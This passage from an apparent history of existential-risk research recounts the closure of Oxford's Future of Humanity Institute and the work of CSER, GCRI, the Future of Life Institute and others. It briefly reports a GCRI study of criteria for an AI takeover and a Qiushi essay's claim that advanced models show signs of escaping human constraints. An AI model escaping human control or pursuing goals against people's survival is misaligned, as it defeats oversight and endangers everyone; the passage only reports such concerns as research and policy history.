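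Torres and other critics saw the email and the apology as evidence that a form of eugenics lay behind longtermism. The institute had some connection to the subject, since its website lists a paper on selecting embryos for cognitive ability among its key papers. But the argument for protecting future generations does not depend on any claim about genes or race, and many longtermists have no interest in enhancement. The email is much weaker evidence of why other people adopted longtermism than of what Bostrom believed in 1996.

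### The end, and the explanations for it

Senior staff had been trying to resolve the institute's difficulties for some time. They considered handing management to a chief executive while Bostrom directed the research, moving to the physics department, joining one of Oxford's colleges, or leaving the university as GovAI had done. They were reluctant to give up the Oxford name, and none of the plans succeeded. Some suspected the philosophy faculty of blocking the move to physics, but they have not published any proof.

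In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. In March 2024 the AI researcher Lewis Hammond learned of the closure from a university computer technician who had come to collect his machine. The institute closed on 16 April. Bostrom later told Ough that he wished he had ended it himself in 2019 or 2020.

Sandberg blames "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", but he also lists the institute's own failures. It did not invest enough in university politics, misjudged how other parts of Oxford would receive its messages, and kept the informal habits of a small group after it became large. In a personal note quoted in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he compared Oxford to a coral reef and the institute to a fish that had grown too big for its hole.

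Oxford has said very little about the closure. *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*, in the Oxford Times, quoted a spokesperson as saying that the university regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close the institute "after such consideration". The statement praised the institute's contribution but gave no reason for closing it. According to Bostrom, whom Oxford has not contradicted, the university told him that it lacked the administrative capacity to manage the institute and that the email had played no part.

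Press critics wrote more about the institute's ideas and donors. Cherwell ran the headline *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*. *End of the Future of Humanity*, in Biopolitical Times, from a group that monitors genetic technology, called effective altruism, longtermism and transhumanism "pernicious ideologies". These are arguments for welcoming the closure and do not show what caused it. *Death in academia*, in the British left-wing newspaper Weekly Worker, was also hostile, but it noted that Oxford had restricted the institute before Bankman-Fried's downfall. It suggested that Bostrom's mixture of disciplines did not suit a department committed to technical analytic philosophy.

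The freeze began more than two years before the email became public, so the email did not cause it. This rules out the simplest version of the scandal theory. In 2019, staff had already listed administrative trouble, including a possible hiring freeze, among the threats to the institute. The freeze, the departures, the decision not to renew contracts and the years of friction over paperwork are all well documented, although mainly by people on the institute's side.

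The faculty's motives can only be inferred. Former staff suspected hostility, and one wondered whether the faculty was jealous. Several thought relations had worsened after a new faculty chair took over in 2018, but the chair declined to comment. A commenter on the LessWrong post had heard that Oxford disliked the rapid hiring of junior staff for the governance and scholars programmes, and another replied that this was only a small part of the explanation. The 2023 scandal may have made the faculty less willing to rescue the institute, but no public document shows that it did.

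The faculty probably did not object to the subject. Another of its research centres, the Global Priorities Institute, studied closely related questions and was still open when Bostrom's institute closed. Its papers were easier for other academics to recognise as philosophy or economics. This fits the view that the problem was the size of Bostrom's institute and how it worked. But the faculty has never explained the freeze, so nobody outside it can say how much each complaint mattered.

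### Where the people and projects went

GovAI, which studies how governments and companies should manage AI, had been independent for almost three years by then and did not depend on the institute's survival. It is the clearest example of the institute's plan to start a field of research and then let it develop elsewhere. Other former staff had moved to AI companies. Jan Leike, for example, helped develop the method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers, led alignment work at OpenAI and then joined Anthropic.

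Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm, where he could keep studying a wide range of subjects. Stuart Armstrong, one of the first AI safety researchers at the institute, co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, continued to study AI strategy. Toby Ord worked on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School. By 2025 he and Fin Moorhouse, another former researcher, had also joined William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, at Forethought. Forethought is a nonprofit in Oxford that studies the transition to superintelligence and has no formal tie to the university.

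Just before the closure, Bostrom published *Deep Utopia*, a book about life after AI has solved most practical problems. He told Ough that he had had enough of academia. Admirers proposed an "FHI of the West" in Berkeley, California. One unnamed member quoted by Sandberg doubted that anyone could rebuild the institute by copying its structure, because it had depended on the right people and a particular intellectual culture. By 2026 its former members were spread across several organisations, most of them outside universities and many concerned mainly with AI.

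Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty of Philosophy, which promised "big-picture thinking" about the future of AI. The lab had entirely new staff and paid much more attention to classical philosophy than FHI had. Ough assumes that Oxford designed it to replace FHI, but the university has not said so. A shortage of administrators can't fully explain the closure if the faculty could take on a new lab that summer, though a small group of philosophers would have been much easier to run.

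## Cambridge, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and centres in other countries

After Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge became the field's best-known university centre. Other researchers have worked outside universities. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute has never had more than five core staff in its fifteen years, and several groups outside Britain and the United States depend on one man's fortune or a few grants.

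### The Cambridge centre

Huw Price, who held Cambridge's Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy, gave the project a base in the university. Jaan Tallinn contributed money he had made from Skype and was very worried about AI. Martin Rees was the Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society, which gave the centre a kind of scientific backing that Bostrom's institute had lacked at its start. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had helped to run that institute, became CSER's first executive director.

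CSER hired biologists, a volcanologist and specialists in law and international relations. They have done less philosophy than their Oxford counterparts and spent more time collecting other specialists' judgements. One of their methods is horizon scanning, an organised search for developments that few people have noticed. In 2017 Bonnie Wintle and colleagues ran a scan of biological engineering with experts from Britain and the United States. The group narrowed 70 possible issues to 20 over several rounds of scoring and discussion, looking for those that were new, important worldwide and little known outside the field. The final list included engineered organisms that could make illegal drugs, and gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. CSER researchers repeated the exercise in 2020 with 38 participants from more countries.

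Scoring in private makes it harder for one senior person to sway the rest, and discussion lets people correct misunderstandings before they score again. But the result is still only the participants' opinion, and a list of 20 issues contains no probabilities. In expert elicitation, specialists give numerical estimates and explain their reasons. This is most useful where records are short, but without longer records nobody can check how well the specialists estimate.

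The centre's work includes a study of volcanic "pinch points" by Lara Mani, Asaf Tzachor and Paul Cole. They found seven places, including Taiwan, the Strait of Malacca and the Mediterranean, where a moderate eruption could cut major trade and communication routes.

The economic damage from an eruption depends on its location as well as its force. The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo in the Philippines was roughly 100 times as powerful as the 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland. But the Icelandic eruption did several times as much economic damage, about $5 billion, because its ash drifted into some of the world's busiest airspace and grounded flights for days. Taiwan's volcanoes are near its capital, a large port and an industry that makes most of the world's advanced computer chips.

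The study identifies the weak points convincingly but is less convincing as evidence of global catastrophe, because $5 billion is a two-thousandth of Bostrom and Ćirković's $10 trillion threshold. To come close, an eruption at a pinch point would have to set off a long chain of other failures, which is the hardest part to study.

The centre has also worked on British policy. In 2020 the House of Lords set up a committee on extreme risks. Rees sat on it, and Shahar Avin, Lalitha Sundaram and three colleagues sent evidence. The committee's 2021 report asked for a government chief risk officer, and the following year the government created a head of resilience instead. CSER had access to the inquiry, but its influence on the result is harder to judge because Covid-19 had given ministers their own reasons to improve their planning.

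In 2020, the UN disaster-risk office and the International Science Council agreed on a list of 302 hazards. They then worked with CSER and the Simon Institute in Geneva to examine which of these could grow into global or existential catastrophes, and published a briefing note in 2023. Sundaram and Mani wrote their review to inform that note, although the review was not published until May 2025.

The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023), the record of a $1 million grant, lists much more of this work. In 2022, CSER produced 24 publications and advised the UN Secretary-General, the World Health Organization, the European Union and the British and American governments, among others. This is a funder's account of its own grantee, and it does not identify any decision that the advice changed.

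### Cambridge's search for permanence

The same grant paid for a five-year post for a director at CSER. The Future of Life Institute said that the centre could not have recruited one without it. Tallinn co-founded both organisations. The historian Matthew Connelly became director in July 2023, but the political scientist S. M. Amadae replaced him in March 2025.

Amadae came from the University of Helsinki and still held the post in 2026. Her research covers nuclear war, climate change and how AI affects people's ability to govern such risks. According to her Institute for Technology and Humanity staff profile, *Sonja Amadae*, she is finishing a book on "computational tyranny", her term for the way digital media increasingly surround human communication and social life. In May 2026 she helped launch an open course on nuclear weapons and warned that a new arms race might be under way, according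 to the University of Cambridge's *geopolitics* news page.

CSER is part of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which also houses the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which researches AI. CSER's parent institute therefore consists of people who already work across disciplines, whereas the Future of Humanity Institute answered to a faculty of philosophers.

The centre has since obtained an endowed chair, which Bostrom's institute never had. Carl Feinberg, a software entrepreneur and friend of Rees, gave several million dollars for a Rees Feinberg Professor of Global Risk. The university invests the money so that the income can pay for the post indefinitely. Rees, in the University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation*, called the gift a step towards making CSER permanent, and Amadae hoped it would attract others of the same size.

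One chair does not make the other staff's jobs secure. In April 2026 CSER was recruiting a researcher for Evidence Exchange, a programme that uses public research funding to help civil servants find and use academic work. University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026) offered a temporary contract at £31,236 to £46,049 a year. Junior researchers at Cambridge still face the insecurity that drove people out of the Oxford institute when it could no longer hire.

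The University of Cambridge's new master's degree in Global Risk and Resilience may do more to establish the subject. Students take two core modules, write an essay in each of the first two terms and finish with a dissertation. They are promised at least 48 hours of seminars and ten hours of individual supervision, six of them for the dissertation. They can then apply to continue to a doctorate in a relevant faculty. A degree is harder to close than a research project because it brings in fees and gives the university a duty to its students. The name also avoids "existential risk", which probably makes the degree easier to explain to employers in insurance or government.

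### The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute

Seth Baum and Tony Barrett built the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) without a campus, students or a charity of its own. According to GCRI, it is a project of Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, an American charity that receives donations on its behalf. This arrangement, called fiscal sponsorship, saves a tiny organisation much of the work of accounting and legal compliance.

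Both founders came from risk analysis, a discipline that grew up around problems such as nuclear reactors and toxic chemicals. Analysts there break a possible disaster into steps, look for evidence about each step, and combine the results. In 2013 Barrett, Baum and a colleague did this for nuclear war between the United States and Russia by false alarm. A simplified version shows how the method works. Let *f* be the number of serious false alarms in a year, *p* the chance that officers cannot rule one out in time, and *q* the chance that leaders then launch their missiles. The expected number of accidental wars per year is:

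*f* × *p* × *q*

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a serious false alarm occurs every two years, that officers fail to rule out one in ten, and that leaders would launch in response to one in a hundred of those. The result is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or one war in 2,000 years. But leaders in the middle of a crisis may already expect an attack. If they would then launch one time in five, the figure for a crisis year is 0.01. With one crisis year in every twenty, the average becomes:

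(0.95 × 0.0005) + (0.05 × 0.01) ≈ 0.001

In this example, crisis years make up 5% of the time but about half of the risk, so a precaution that works only during crises could be very valuable. Anyone who rejects the answer can point to the number they would change, which is not possible with the Doomsday Clock. The weak point is *q*, because no leader has ever launched nuclear missiles in response to a false alarm. The analyst has to infer it from near misses and from what is known about procedures.

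The institute collected more of those near misses in 2018, in a model covering 14 routes to nuclear war and 60 historical incidents. In one incident, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing a fence, which he mistook for an intruder, and raised the alarm. The wrong bell rang at Volk Field in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to aircraft armed with nuclear weapons.

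GCRI also studies cases in which reducing one danger might increase another. In a 2019 paper, Baum considered keeping nuclear explosives to deflect asteroids. The explosives might save the world from an impact, but they would also give governments a reason to keep nuclear weapons or develop new ones. A specialist in only asteroids or only arms control might overlook part of this tradeoff.

Baum has found few donors for such work. In GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), he blamed this on an environment "more interested in targeted work on specific risks", but took full responsibility for the institute's small size. Its core team peaked at five in 2021 and 2022. Barrett left in late 2024 for the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress had told to assess global catastrophic risks, and remained only as an adviser to GCRI. That left Baum as the only core member, and the institute considered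 disbanding.

It nevertheless reported five publications that year. One was a survey of 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other scientists about the origin of Covid-19. Another set out seven criteria for judging whether a language model could take over the world, and found that the models of the time fell short on all of them. The institute also advised 23 people who wanted to enter the field and introduced some of them to its contacts.

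That is a lot for so few people, though its output can't be compared precisely with its budget. The EA Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute* reports that GCRI had received nearly $450,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by June 2022. This is less than 3% of the single grant that Open Philanthropy made to Bostrom's institute in 2018. GCRI also had other income, and the number of papers would be a poor measure of their quality.

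In 2026 Baum was still executive director and was moving the institute in a new direction. On his website, Baum (2026) says he has come to think that his own career helped to weaken American democracy, because experts like him gave politically neutral advice directly to officials, which left out ordinary citizens and built no public support for the policies. He now wants to help organise citizens, and points to the 1980s campaigns against nuclear arms, which he thinks helped to end the Cold War. Historians would dispute how much those campaigns contributed, as they do for Pugwash.

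The institute still does research. In August 2026 Baum and four co-authors with experience of military affairs published a report on how armed forces affect catastrophic risk, through research and disaster relief as well as fighting. The institute also held a written symposium on world peace in March of that year. With one permanent researcher, GCRI now depends heavily on outside collaborators.

### Stockholm, Geneva, Amsterdam and the Spanish-speaking world

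The Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm has had a steadier source of money. László Szombatfalvy, a Hungarian refugee who became a successful investor in Sweden, founded it in 2012 and gave it a large part of his fortune. He believed countries could not manage global dangers with the international institutions they had. In 2017 the foundation opened a competition to design better ones, offering up to $5 million in prizes, and received more than 2,700 entries. The following year it divided $1.8 million among three winners. No government has adopted any of the winning designs as a whole.

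The foundation also publishes a regular report on catastrophic risks. The latest edition covers climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, asteroids, and AI in military decision-making, according to Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth’s Stability, New Report Warns* (2025). Researchers who worry about superintelligence would find that last heading narrow. The list reflects the foundation's choice of authors, who include Johan Rockström, a leading earth scientist. Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) notes that they all conclude the world needs better global governance. Szombatfalvy began with the same belief, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if a neutral body had chosen them.

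The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance works in Geneva, close to the UN agencies. Maxime Stauffer and Konrad Seifert founded it in 2021, with early funding from donors connected with effective altruism. They named it after Herbert Simon, who studied how people make decisions with limited information. The institute mostly advises and trains diplomats and officials. Stauffer was lead author of the 2023 hazard study, the institute's clearest joint product with CSER. The two organisations also ran a network where officials and academics discussed the governance of extreme risks. Stauffer was still at the institute in 2025, when he helped with Sundaram and Mani's review.

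In Amsterdam, Otto Barten founded the Existential Risk Observatory in 2021 to inform the public, relying on small grants and donations. It places articles in newspapers, holds debates and, unusually for an advocacy group, has tried to measure whether such publicity works. In surveys of American and Dutch readers, its researchers asked people to name the most likely causes of human extinction, showed them an article or video about AI, and asked again. More people named AI the second time, but the surveys do not show how long people remember the message or whether they act on it. By 2024 the Observatory had moved from informing people to proposing a treaty under which countries would stop training more powerful AI systems if official safety institutes judged that control was at risk.

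Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, whose name is Spanish for "global catastrophic risks", tries to make the subject useful to governments in Spain and Latin America. It too has relied on effective-altruist money. In 2023 its researchers worked with ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after a disaster, on a plan for what Argentina should do if smoke from a nuclear war or dust from an eruption dimmed the sun for several years. Argentina normally grows far more food than its people eat, so it might avoid famine by planting hardier crops and feeding less grain to animals. The plan is more specific than most of the field's advice, but it is untested. The organisation later renamed itself an observatory, though Sundaram and Mani still listed it under its old name in 2025.

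### Kyoto, Beijing and Africa

Sundaram and Mani write that no institution in Asia or Africa explicitly focuses on global catastrophic or existential risk, but their appendix seems to contradict this. It lists a graduate school at Kyoto University and a centre at Peking University among university institutes devoted mainly to such risks.

Kyoto University's Graduate School of Advanced Integrated Studies in Human Survivability opened in 2013 with support from a Japanese government programme for new doctoral courses. The school mainly trains students, who take a five-year course that combines science, policy and practical projects. It uses "human survivability" to cover a broad set of social and environmental problems, including energy, food and natural disasters, most of which would not kill even a tenth of humanity.

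Peking University's Centre for Philosophy and the Future of Humanity has a name much like that of Bostrom's institute, but its subject is philosophy, and a philosopher can study humanity's future without studying how it might end. The sentence in the review is therefore defensible if "explicitly" means using the field's own terms, and the appendix's list is too broad. The list also includes the Future of Humanity Institute, which had closed a year earlier. Concordia AI, the best-known safety group in Beijing, is a social enterprise that Brian Tse founded in 2020. It has published detailed surveys of Chinese AI safety research since 2023, but it is not a generalist centre because it works only on AI.

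The appendix also includes an African body, the African Centre for Disaster Studies in South Africa, which works mainly on ordinary disasters such as floods and droughts. The ILINA Program in Nairobi comes closest to being an African group within the field. Cecil Abungu, a Kenyan legal scholar with ties to CSER, started it to train African researchers, and it has concentrated on AI. In 2024, a GCRI fellow worked on the field's development in Africa. African researchers also contribute through institutions that do not call their subject existential risk. Fatima Denton, who directs a UN University institute on Africa's natural resources, and David Obura, who heads a marine research organisation in East Africa, both wrote for the Global Challenges Foundation's latest report.

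### Human survival in a Chinese party journal

On 16 November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), published an essay by 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). The essay included the idea that AI could threaten human survival. Officials read *Qiushi* for guidance on the Party's thinking, and it has far more political weight than any research centre.

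The author wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. In an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. The term usually means a process in which AI systems design better AI systems, faster and faster. The Chinese phrase, *zhineng baofa*, is less exact, and some Chinese readers take it to mean only a burst of progress.

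Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. In the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports his view and adds that some may see the essay as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy.

The rest of the essay supports that caution. The warning is one sentence in a long list that also covers faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The author gives about as much attention to inequality, citing World Bank figures that put 87% of large models and 91% of venture capital for AI in a few rich countries. The essay calls for firm safety limits and for AI to remain under human control, but not for slower development. It recommends starting international cooperation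 with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, which would presumably leave dangers to human survival until later.

Still, the sentence was probably deliberate. Eleven days later, Qiushi's website (求是网) reprinted it in a shorter version of the essay, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), though the editors could easily have cut it.

It also fits what Sheehan had found elsewhere in China. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang (2026) looked at Chinese reactions to a September essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of the most powerful models and tighter controls on chip exports to China. China's foreign ministry dismissed the essay as fearmongering. Sheehan and Zhuang noticed that the official attacks were mostly about Amodei's description of China and hardly mentioned slowing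 down. Many Chinese specialists doubted his motives or thought the plan unworkable, but some influential ones were increasingly worried about the same risks.

The *Qiushi* essay takes a similar position, accepting the danger but condemning export controls and exclusive clubs of countries. President Trump said on 20 November, a day after meeting Xi Jinping, that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short account of the meeting gave little more detail, and nobody has shown that the essay was connected with the talks. The essay does not mention any existential-risk centre, so it is poor evidence that the field's institutions had influenced the Party.

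### Independence, stability and reach

A university centre has the best chance of reaching officials, because a professor from Cambridge can expect a reply from a minister's office. CSER also had a founder in the House of Lords. GCRI lacks that standing and has to rely on its publications and personal contacts. An advocacy group such as the Existential Risk Observatory can reach newspaper readers much faster than either, because it doesn't have to wait for academic reviewers. But its audience has good reason to ask whether it would publicise a finding that weakened its case.

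No arrangement makes an organisation fully independent. CSER's academics can publish conclusions their university dislikes, but they needed a campaigning organisation to pay for their director. Baum can switch from studying asteroids to studying democracy without a superior stopping him, but he has had to deal with donors who prefer specialised work. The Global Challenges Foundation doesn't have to please donors because its founder supplied the money, but he also brought a firm opinion about the solution.

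CSER is now the most likely of these bodies to exist in twenty years because it has an endowed chair and a degree course. GCRI could end if one person left, but it can survive on very little money and has outlasted Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which was far larger and richer.

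## The Future of Life Institute: conferences, grants and open letters

The founders of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which paid for the Cambridge centre's director, were Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; Jaan Tallinn; the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre; Meia Chita-Tegmark, who studied autism at Boston University; and Viktoriya Krakovna, a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard. According to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, FLI spent $22,410 in 2014 and reported no salaries until 2021. Five volunteers could not do much research, but they knew scientists and rich people and could bring them together.

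### Puerto Rico, January 2015

In 2014, most people who worried publicly about superintelligence were not AI researchers, and many AI researchers found the worry silly or insulting. Tegmark wanted to move the subject "from worrying to working", a phrase from his later book quoted in the study guide SuperSummary. He meant that people who disagreed about the danger might still agree on research worth starting.

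The institute asked leading AI researchers to help organise the meeting. The organising committee included Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, and the three founders of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought a year earlier. An invitation from them was harder to dismiss than one from a physicist and a philosopher. The programme and group photograph in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) show that about 80 people came to San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. They included economists, lawyers, Google executives, much of the staff of Bostrom's institute, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Tallinn helped pay for the meeting.

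The four main sessions covered jobs, the prospects for human-level AI, the law, and whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction. Bostrom, Tallinn and Musk spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion, and its panel included Shane Legg of DeepMind and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for more than a decade. The organisers left two hours each afternoon for "free play" and small discussions on the beach.

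They admitted no journalists, and nobody could share another person's remarks without permission. The stated reason was to keep the discussion candid. Pugwash had held private meetings for the same reason, but its participants were protecting themselves from governments, while the AI researchers mostly wanted to avoid headlines about killer robots.

An open letter followed within days. Its signers called for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" and attached a list of suitable problems. They did not mention extinction. DeepMind's founders and the research heads of several large companies signed the letter, which was easy for researchers to support because it called for more research in their own field.

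On 15 January Musk announced a gift of $10 million. He explained that leading AI researchers were saying safety mattered and he agreed with them (Siegel, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*). Although the gift closely followed the letter, Musk had probably decided to give before most of the signatures came in, since Tegmark's book describes the news of the gift as the climax of the conference itself. The agreement he saw among the people in the room may have influenced him more than the public list did.

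### How the first grants were divided

In March, the Future of Life Institute (2015) reported that about 300 teams had applied, requesting roughly $100 million in total. Reviewers invited the strongest quarter to submit full proposals by 17 May, and a panel chose the winners in late June. Musk had allotted $6 million to this round, to be spent at $2 million a year for three years. The yearly limit caused a problem because a one-year project could draw only on the first year's money. If the panel chose many short projects, it would run out of money in the first year and have some left over in the third.

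Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, which helped with both the shortage and the timetable. The panel could then fund 37 projects for about $7 million, and the institute held back Musk's other $4 million for later. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists the winners. Bostrom's strategy centre received the largest award. Tom Dietterich, president of the main American association of AI researchers, studied how a system could recognise a situation its designers had not imagined. Paul Christiano proposed systems that would act as a human operator would want, without needing approval for every step. Seth Baum of GCRI applied his usual risk analysis to superintelligence.

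Open Philanthropy liked the results but criticized the process. Applicants were unsure what kinds of research qualified. Reviewers told finalists that requests under $100,000 had a better chance, so large laboratories had little reason to complete a long application. Some strong teams withdrew, and Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly why the winners included little work on deep learning, the method behind nearly all later progress in AI.

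A year and a half later, Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme. Grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and taken part in 87 workshops. The reviewers thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow and nine others were good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them directly. They had also become more worried that some researchers were relabelling work they would have done anyway. According to the review, an official at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, contacted Russell partly because of the 2015 letter, and Russell then argued for similar wording in one of the agency's calls for proposals.

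### The Asilomar principles

The institute held a second conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. In 1975 biologists had met there to agree on rules for genetic engineering, after voluntarily halting some experiments. Tallinn, Huw Price and Martin Rees spoke or sat on panels at the 2017 conference, according to CSER (2017).

Before the meeting, the organisers collected proposed principles from existing reports on AI and asked the participants to comment. Small groups then rewrote them, and the institute kept only those that at least 90% of participants supported. The final list has 23 principles, divided into research, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. One is that developers should cooperate so that competition does not lead them to cut corners on safety. Another is that planning against catastrophic and existential risks should be in proportion to their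 expected impact. A third is that strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI should be avoided because researchers had reached no consensus about them.

A 90% rule shows where a group agrees, but it excludes proposals that would burden a large minority. None of the principles has a deadline, a test or a penalty. The heads of rival laboratories could all endorse the principle about racing and still race, since each could believe that the others were cutting corners. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018 without committing itself to anything.

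### The Buterin gift

In 2020 the institute spent $468,809. The following year Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it digital coins worth about 1,400 times as much, $665.8 million according to the website InfluenceWatch.

The coins were mostly Shiba Inu, a joke currency named after a breed of dog. Its anonymous creator had sent Buterin half of all the coins, expecting him never to sell. Buterin started giving them away in May 2021, and Fortune (2021) reported that the price fell 33% after his donation to an Indian Covid-19 fund. Selling a large share of any small currency pushes its price down, so the quoted value of such a gift is a poor guide to what a charity can get for it. The institute's tax filing for 2021 shows a loss of $123.6 million on sales of assets. If all of that loss came from Buterin's coins, the gift was worth about $542 million to the institute.

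| Year | Donations received | Total spent | Grants made | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | not listed | $2.4 million |
| 2021 | $670.5 million | $16.1 million | not listed | $537.1 million |
| 2022 | $0.02 million | $379.0 million | $372.7 million | $11.6 million |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | $16.3 million | $9.9 million | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | $17.4 million | $8.4 million | $5.1 million |
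| 2025 | $45.2 million | $46.2 million | $26.7 million | $4.3 million |

In 2022, an unusual year, the Future of Life Institute lost $150.8 million on investments and gave $372.7 million to charitable organisations, according to its *Statements of Financial Position*, which do not name the recipients. Its *2022 Annual Report* (2023) puts the year's spending on its own activities at $4.4 million and describes five selected grants worth $3.7 million in total. Neither document explains where the other 99% of the grant money went.

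The Future of Life Institute probably moved much of Buterin's money to sister organisations in 2022 and now draws on it from there. The institute says it covers its yearly shortfall from an "endowment", but it held only $1.2 million at the end of 2023 and has since spent more than $60 million. Its *Financial Statements* for 2025 show that 99% of its income came from one donor and list $45.2 million from the Lightcone Foundation, a related nonprofit with Aguirre on its board. Such an arrangement is legal and fairly common among charities, but someone reading only the annual reports would not learn of it. The institute's *Finances* page says that Buterin has no part in the institute's decisions and that it refuses money from large technology companies.

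The grants the institute describes went mainly to AI safety. In 2023 it gave $1.9 million to the research group FAR AI and $1.4 million to a new team at the Alignment Research Center that tested models for dangerous abilities. It also committed several million dollars to research on the effects of nuclear war. In 2024 it gave $1.5 million to the Federation of American Scientists, the atomic scientists' old lobby, to study how AI affects nuclear and other global risks. By 2025 the institute was spending $5.8 million on marketing and communications, more than on its payroll.

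### The six-month pause

The letter that made the institute famous is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its language model GPT-4. The signers called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, though other AI research could continue. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and imposed by governments if the companies would not agree quickly. Developers were to use the time to write shared safety rules that independent experts would audit.

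The signatories included Russell, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) gives a final count of more than 33,000 signatories. None of the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic signed, although DeepMind's founders had signed the 2015 letter.

Anyone could fill in the online form, and in the first days the list of signatories included the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, none of whom had signed. The institute removed the false names and stopped displaying new ones until its staff could check them. The mistake did not affect the argument, but it was embarrassing because the institute was relying on the names to get attention.

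Some of the sharpest criticism came from Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and a colleague, whose paper on the dangers of large language models was cited in the letter's first footnote. They replied that the signers had focused on imaginary digital minds and ignored the harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for their products. Their criticism was partly unfair, since the letter also raised concerns about propaganda and lost jobs. But a pause on larger models would have left every existing one in use, so it would have done little about the harms they described.

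Developers had different complaints. Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. LeCun and Andrew Ng, a former head of Google's deep-learning project, thought a pause would hold back useful research and that governments had no sensible way to enforce one. Others pointed out that a pause only some companies observed would help the rest catch up. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short.

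The institute answered in April with a policy paper proposing outside audits, tracking of large stocks of computing power, legal liability for harm, national AI agencies and labels for AI-generated content. These proposals were more practical than the letter, and several would also have suited the ethics researchers, but they did not solve the problem of a company that refuses to stop.

No major laboratory announced a pause in the next six months. Google was training its Gemini models, Anthropic released Claude 2, and Meta released Llama 2 for almost anyone to download. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. Altman told the US Senate in May that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. He had said much the same when rejecting the letter in April, and he presented this as the company's own schedule rather than as compliance with the letter.

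### From a pause to a prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the institute published a much shorter statement. The signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and controllably. In a poll of American adults that the institute released with the statement, 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed.

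The 2023 letter had a date and a rough technical limit, so anyone could see within six months that it had failed. The statement has neither, so its demand can stand until someone builds superintelligence. It is also stricter, because the ban it calls for could last for ever. The signers formed an odder coalition, which included the deep-learning pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, the conservative strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to Barack Obama. Musk did not sign this time. Dean Ball, who had recently left a White House post on AI policy, objected that nobody could turn such a vague demand into policy. A company can say that its next model is not superintelligence, and the statement gives a regulator no way to decide which training run to forbid.

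By 2026 the institute had become a group of organisations. Its accounts from June that year list related bodies for Europe and Asia, and another called Future of Life Action and Research. The institute continued to make grants, lobby and run publicity campaigns. It had grown from five volunteers in 2014 to more than 35 employees.

### What a letter can be shown to do

The pause letter drew wide press coverage. The institute counted more than 1,300 articles that mentioned it in one six-month period, and reporters routinely asked politicians and AI executives about the proposed pause. The May 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction risk also drew wide coverage, so the effects of the letter and the statement on later coverage are hard to separate.

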